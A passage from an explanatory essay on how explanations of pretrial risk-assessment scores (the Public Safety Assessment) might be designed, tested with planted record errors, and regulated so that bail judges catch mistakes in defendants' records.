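Yacoby and colleagues tested one way of presenting one kind of explanation. Other designs might confuse judges less or give them information they have a reason to use. Most experiments on these designs used lay people and invented tasks, so researchers can use the results to choose what to try in court, but not to conclude what would work there.

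### A tool the judge can question

Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask about a specific change instead of giving them a long list of changes. If Jay McGrath's lawyer shows that he was in the hospital during one of his missed hearings, the judge could mark that hearing as excused and see the recommendation change from D to B. The judge would have a reason for asking before seeing the answer, and would be less likely to mistake a change they had just made for a new fact.

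A query tool could also handle changes that the study's boxes couldn't, such as excusing a hearing and removing a wrongly recorded jail sentence at the same time.

The rules of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) complicate this design. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR) requires courts to answer the nine factors using only the data and definitions in its manuals. A missed hearing that led to a warrant would still count, even if the absence was excused. The judge's version would therefore have to appear beside the official score as an unofficial calculation, or another judge reviewing the case later might mistake it for the official result.

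Judges could also misuse the tool by trying different changes until it produced the recommendation they wanted, or they might excuse missed hearings more readily for white defendants than for Black ones. A log of their questions would let the court check for both problems. But judges might still not use the tool, even if they were enthusiastic at first. The public defenders who wanted sentencing predictions ignored them once they had them.

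### A prompt to check the record

A simpler design would tell the court which recorded facts the recommendation depends on and ask someone to confirm them. McGrath's report might say that the recommendation would be lower without his second recent missed hearing or his past incarceration, and give the date and court for each. This design uses the same calculation as a counterfactual explanation, but it asks for a specific action and mentions only facts already in his record.

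Some courts already have the information they would need. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where the PSA report listed the events in the defendant's criminal history that each answer was based on. But the Utah judges made their first decision from a paper file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. A judge in that position could check whether a warrant existed but couldn't ask why McGrath had missed court. The prompt would be more useful if it reached the defense lawyer and a pretrial officer before the decision.

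If checking a report took a minute, and one report in 50 contained a mistake that changed the recommendation, staff would need 50 minutes to find each such mistake. That is a lot for a judge with five minutes per case but reasonable for a clerk. These numbers are invented, and a court would need to audit its own records to find the real error rate. APPR already requires courts to have an ongoing process for checking that scores are accurate, so the prompt could become part of it.

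The facts that matter most to a recommendation aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong. The court would also have to decide which answers to check. Confirming only the facts that count against defendants would correct mistakes that hurt them but miss charges that nobody had recorded. Also checking every "no" answer would be more even-handed, but staff would then be looking for new reasons to restrict people.

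### The full points table

The judge could see how the tool added up the defendant's points, without any hypothetical facts. McGrath's table would look like this:

| McGrath's record | Failure-to-appear points | New-arrest points |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more recent missed hearings | 4 | 2 |
| An older missed hearing | 1 | – |
| A misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| A past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 |
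| **Total** | **6** | **5** |
| **Score** | **5** | **4** |
| **Totals that give this score** | **5–6** | **5–6** |

The table shows what the tool has already counted, which might discourage judges from counting the missed hearings again. It could also have helped P8, a judge who thought the new-arrest score described the current charge. For the young defendant P8 was discussing, the table would have shown two points for age and none for the charge.

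Judges could still wrongly assume that twice the points means twice the risk. To see what would happen without one missed hearing, a judge would have to subtract points from both totals, convert the new totals to scores and look up the result in the release matrix. Few judges would do that during a hearing, so the table would work best alongside a query tool.

Experiments with similar explanations give little reason to expect better decisions. Green and Chen's list of reasons had no significant benefit, and the lists of factor weights that Xuan, Small and colleagues tested misled people more than counterfactuals did. Although the PSA's points are exact and the weights in such lists are often estimates, people can still draw wrong conclusions from exact numbers.

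### Comparing the judge's choice with the tool's

If a judge chooses option B for McGrath and the tool recommends D, an explanation could focus on that disagreement. It might show that the county's matrix gives B only when both scores are at least one step lower than McGrath's, and that his missed hearings account for most of his failure-to-appear score. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation. It compares two possible decisions about the same person, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows how a different record would change the decision.

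In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 628 people. Participants chose which of seven kinds of exercise best suited fictional characters with different goals and abilities. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice. Others saw an explanation of why the AI chose one exercise over the one that a second model predicted most people would choose. Another group chose first and then saw the AI's choice compared with their own.

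Everyone then did five more tasks without help. After adjustment for earlier performance, people who had seen the comparison with a predicted choice got 47 percent right, compared with 39 percent for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32 percent for people who had never had AI help. People who had chosen first got 43 percent right, which was not significantly better than the group that had seen ordinary explanations.

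The comparisons didn't protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 58 percent of the time with either the predicted comparison or the ordinary explanation, and 59 percent of the time when they had chosen first. Across all kinds of AI help, people answered 14 percent of these tasks correctly, compared with 29 percent for people without AI. People who chose first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted comparison. This is relevant to the 2022 study because its judges had to choose before they saw an explanation.

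What judges would learn is also less clear, because bail cases lack the correct answers that an expert model provided for the exercise task. A judge might choose B because of something the lawyer said, and the tool could respond only with facts it already had. Where a tool does worse than the judges, as the PSA did in Dane County, teaching judges to weigh cases more as the tool does could make their decisions worse.

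Judges may also differ in how much they gain from comparisons. In the exercise experiment, people who scored high on open-minded thinking learned more from the predicted comparison than people who scored low. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) argues that designers should adapt explanations to users' characteristics and expectations. A court would find that difficult because it would need to justify showing different judges different information about similar defendants.

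### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical change would be to remove the recommendation. Computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and called it evaluative AI. The system gives evidence for and against each possibility, and the person decides. For McGrath, the screen might list his minor charge and lack of violent convictions as evidence for release and his recent missed hearings as evidence against it, without displaying a D.

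Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version based on the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

Weight of evidence = log [P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false)]

Suppose 40 percent of people who miss court have a recent missed hearing on their record, compared with 20 percent of people who attend. The ratio is 2, so the fact doubles the odds that someone will miss court, and its weight is positive. A fact more common among people who attend has a negative weight. In the experiments, people were more accurate and relied less on the AI when they saw this kind of evidence than when they saw recommendations, although they rejected good advice slightly more often.

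In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. People who saw evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as people who saw only a recommendation, but they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9.

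The researchers also measured how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, then:

Sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

Threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve. One person might accept 60 percent of real themes and 20 percent of false ones, while another accepts 80 and 40 percent. If half the themes are real, both people are right 70 percent of the time and have the same sensitivity, but the second person has a lower threshold and accepts more false themes.

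Recommendations lowered people's thresholds compared with having no AI help, and recommendations with explanations lowered them most. Letting people explore other interpretations alongside a recommendation didn't prevent the drop, which is a concern for the query tool. Evidence without a recommendation lowered thresholds less, and that drop could be due to chance. The published comparisons are with people who had no AI help, so they don't show that evidence alone is better than a recommendation.

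If recommendations affected judges in the same way, they could cause a legal problem that accuracy figures wouldn't show. The federal bail statute requires clear and convincing evidence of danger before detention, and a screen shouldn't lead judges to accept weaker evidence. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise doesn't protect people from this effect, because participants who knew more about the task had thresholds similar to everyone else's. The participants were lay people doing word puzzles, so the conclusion may not apply to experienced judges.

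Evaluative AI would also take time that bail courts may not have. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for serious decisions in fields such as medicine and law when the decision-maker has time to explore the options. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) argues that a good summary of the information could help medical teams in emergencies without reducing their control. Busy bail courts make decisions at scale, and Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for such decisions.

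The more serious difficulty is that the PSA provides no evidence about the release options. It can suggest how likely McGrath is to miss court, but not whether fortnightly meetings would help him attend more than a monthly phone call would. A screen that listed his missed hearings as evidence "for D" would present the county's policy as a research finding.

### Sensitivity reports for the court

The judges thought their job was to decide about the actual defendant, which makes a bail hearing an awkward place to explain how a tool behaves in general. The officials who adopt the tool and write the release matrix have a better use for that information. An analyst could rerun a year of cases and report how often each fact changes the recommendation:

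Sensitivity to a fact = cases where changing it alters the recommendation / all cases tested

If removing the age points changed the recommendation for 300 of 2,000 defendants, the sensitivity to age would be 15 percent. Officials could compare this figure with local evidence on whether age predicts missed hearings or arrests. They could also look for cases where a small change in risk causes a large change in supervision.

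APPR advises each court to have a team of officials and community members review its pretrial practices at least every three to six months, and that team would be an obvious audience for these reports. The team couldn't change the PSA's points, because the terms of use forbid it, but it could change the matrix or stop using the tool. The team might also ignore the report, as the judges ignored theirs. An average for the whole county wouldn't help McGrath if his own record contained a mistake, so this design would work better alongside checks on individual cases than as a replacement for them.

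### Marking a hypothetical and training judges to use it

If a court shows hypothetical changes, each line should first state what is true of the defendant. Instead of an arrow from "No" to "Yes", McGrath's screen could say, "He has no pending charge. If he had had one, the tool would have recommended F." It would probably also help to move the explanation to a separate page about the tool, away from the facts about the defendant.

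A hurried reader may remember the wrong half of a sentence however it is worded, so the safest choice is never to display anything untrue that would count against the defendant. The screen could show what the score would be without something already in the record, such as a missed hearing, but never what it would be with an extra conviction or charge. A judge who misread it could still be too lenient, but couldn't detain someone over a conviction that doesn't exist. However, the explanation would nearly always point toward leniency, so judges would get an incomplete picture of how the tool works.

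Training could be more practical than it was in the 2022 study. A course could use cases in which one record turns out to be wrong, another has an innocent explanation and a third is correct. Judges would decide when the explanation of the score mattered and get feedback on their decisions. Training them only on cases with mistakes might teach them to depart from every recommendation.

### A test with planted errors

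The most useful test would give judges real reasons to use an explanation and measure whether they used it. Researchers can't plant false convictions in real bail files, so the first part of the test would have to use simulated hearings. The participants should be people who do this work, including judges, defense lawyers and pretrial officers.

The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one version of the report. Some would get the ordinary PSA report and a second chance to decide, but no explanation. The 2022 study had no such group. The rest would get the original boxes, a query tool, or a prompt to check the record.

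Each participant would then decide a mix of cases. Some files would contain an error that changed the recommendation, such as another person's missed hearing, and a document that revealed the error. Others would contain an error that did not affect the recommendation, or no error. After each decision, the researchers would ask what was in the defendant's record, to check whether the participant had mistaken a hypothetical change for a fact.

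A good explanation should change a judge's decision when the record is wrong, and not otherwise. Counting every changed decision as a success would reward judges for being suspicious of every record. The researchers should therefore report how often judges corrected for real errors, how often they corrected for errors that weren't there, and how long they took. Pairs of cases that differed only in the defendant's race would show whether race affected how hard judges looked for mistakes.

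Eight judges wouldn't be enough. Suppose judges catch 10 percent of planted errors with the ordinary report and 30 percent with the prompt. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 62 cases with errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But decisions by the same judge tend to be alike, so the number of judges needed in each group is:

Judges per group = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

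Here n is 62, m is the number of such cases each judge decides, and ρ measures how similar one judge's decisions are to each other. If each judge decided ten cases and ρ were 0.2, each group would need about 18 judges, so a study of four versions would need 72.

The second part would take place in working courts and build on the Utah trial, which randomly assigned whether each defendant's judge saw the PSA report. The trial's data include 9,855 first arrests. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, seeing the report raised the share of cases in which judges ordered it from about 20 percent to 28 percent (calculated from counts given by Imai and colleagues).

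Researchers should assign explanations by judge or by court rather than by defendant, because a judge who learned from an explanation in one case could apply the lesson in the next case without one. They would also need a very large trial to detect a small effect. If explanations raised the share of release recommendations that judges followed from 28 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 8,000 cases with that recommendation in each group, and more after accounting for the similarity of decisions by the same judge.

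A working court would need fewer cases to measure effects that are more common, such as staff correcting a record before the hearing. Independent auditors could check a random sample of files and alert the court immediately to any mistakes. The researchers should repeat the simulated cases after six and twelve months, and use the computer logs to see who still opens the explanations. A good result in the first week wouldn't be enough, because judges in Kentucky and Travis County went back to their old habits within months or years.

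If judges used the explanations to correct planted errors, the original eight probably ignored theirs because the survey gave them little reason to use them. If judges understood the explanations and still ignored clear errors, that would greatly strengthen the idea that such explanations conflict with judicial reasoning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for research on how responses to AI advice vary among judges and settings. This design could contribute to that research if it included both courts with live hearings and courts that decide from paper files.

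### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules on these questions, although it doesn't govern American bail courts. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping judges research facts and apply the law. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

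These duties are not yet fully in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply only from December 2, 2027. Lawmakers postponed these rules, including the oversight duty in Article 14, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline gives no separate date for the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter and may formally have applied since August. But that right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before the other rules apply.

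The amendments that took effect in July 2026 also softened the Act's rule on training. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organizations that use AI must support their staff's understanding of it but needn't guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy". A court could meet that duty with a course that left some judges confused. The Act also may not cover a tool as simple as the PSA, because it defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and the PSA adds up fixed points.

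In the United States, the best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score at sentencing, because the tool's developer kept its method secret. The court rejected his claim, noting that he could check the personal information used in the score. But it required written warnings about the tool's limits, barred judges from making a score the deciding factor in a sentence, and required them to explain their other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

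*Loomis* concerns sentencing and binds only Wisconsin courts, but its reasoning supports some designs more than others. The court cared about whether a defendant could check the inputs, which a verification prompt would make easier, but it didn't require counterfactual explanations. In *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), the US Supreme Court overturned the sentence of a man who had no lawyer because the judge had relied on false assumptions about his criminal record. A judge who detained someone over a hypothetical conviction would be making much the same mistake, though at an earlier stage of the case.

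An explanation that judges ignore may still serve the purpose of such rules, depending on who needs it. Even if the judge never reads it, it can help McGrath's lawyer if it arrives before the hearing and shows the records behind the score. An explanation delivered a week later might satisfy a right to be informed, but McGrath could have spent that week in jail.

An explanation that judges ignore does very little to safeguard their own use of the tool. A court could install the boxes, train its judges and keep a record of both without catching any more errors. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, warns that the EU's guarantees of explanation and human oversight may remain largely formal unless people can scrutinize AI output effectively. She is writing about generative AI, but the 2022 study is an example of the same problem with a much simpler tool. Regulators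 who want oversight to work should ask for evidence that people catch mistakes, as well as proof that an explanation was available.

A judge who reads an explanation, finds no reason to doubt the record and keeps the same decision has used the explanation properly. Requiring explanations to change a certain number of decisions would encourage judges to make unnecessary changes. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know when a change is justified.

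### Whether explanation is the wrong remedy

Some critics object to the tools themselves, and better explanations would not resolve their objections. Besides unequal policing, Yacoby and colleagues cite arguments that the tools make policies associated with mass incarceration look scientific and move discretion from judges to the tools' designers. If an arrest is a poor measure of who commits crimes, the new-arrest score predicts the wrong thing, however well it is explained. Clear explanations could even make matters worse by making a disputed tool look accountable.

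Risk scores also don't show whether an intervention would help, which every bail decision depends on. Imai and colleagues point out that a score estimates only what will happen if the court does nothing. Suppose McGrath and another defendant each have a 35 percent chance of missing court. Meetings with an officer would cut McGrath's risk to 15 percent but leave the other man's unchanged, perhaps because he can't get time off work. Their scores and explanations could be identical, yet the meetings would make sense only for McGrath.

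Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" based on what would happen under each decision. It distinguishes between people who would stay out of trouble either way, people whom cash bail would keep from being arrested, and people for whom bail would backfire or make no difference. Officials would also have to state how bad they think each kind of mistake is, including jailing someone who would have done no harm. The effects of each decision are hard to estimate because nobody can observe what the same person would have done under two different decisions, and the researchers haven't built a triage score for courts to use. A score designed to prevent arrests would also still rely on arrest data.

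The criticism is a good reason not to let explanations replace the decision about whether a court should use a risk tool at all, but it is a weaker reason to withhold information from defendants while the tool is in use. McGrath's lawyer could think the court should stop using the PSA and still want to know that another man's missed hearing had made McGrath's recommendation stricter.
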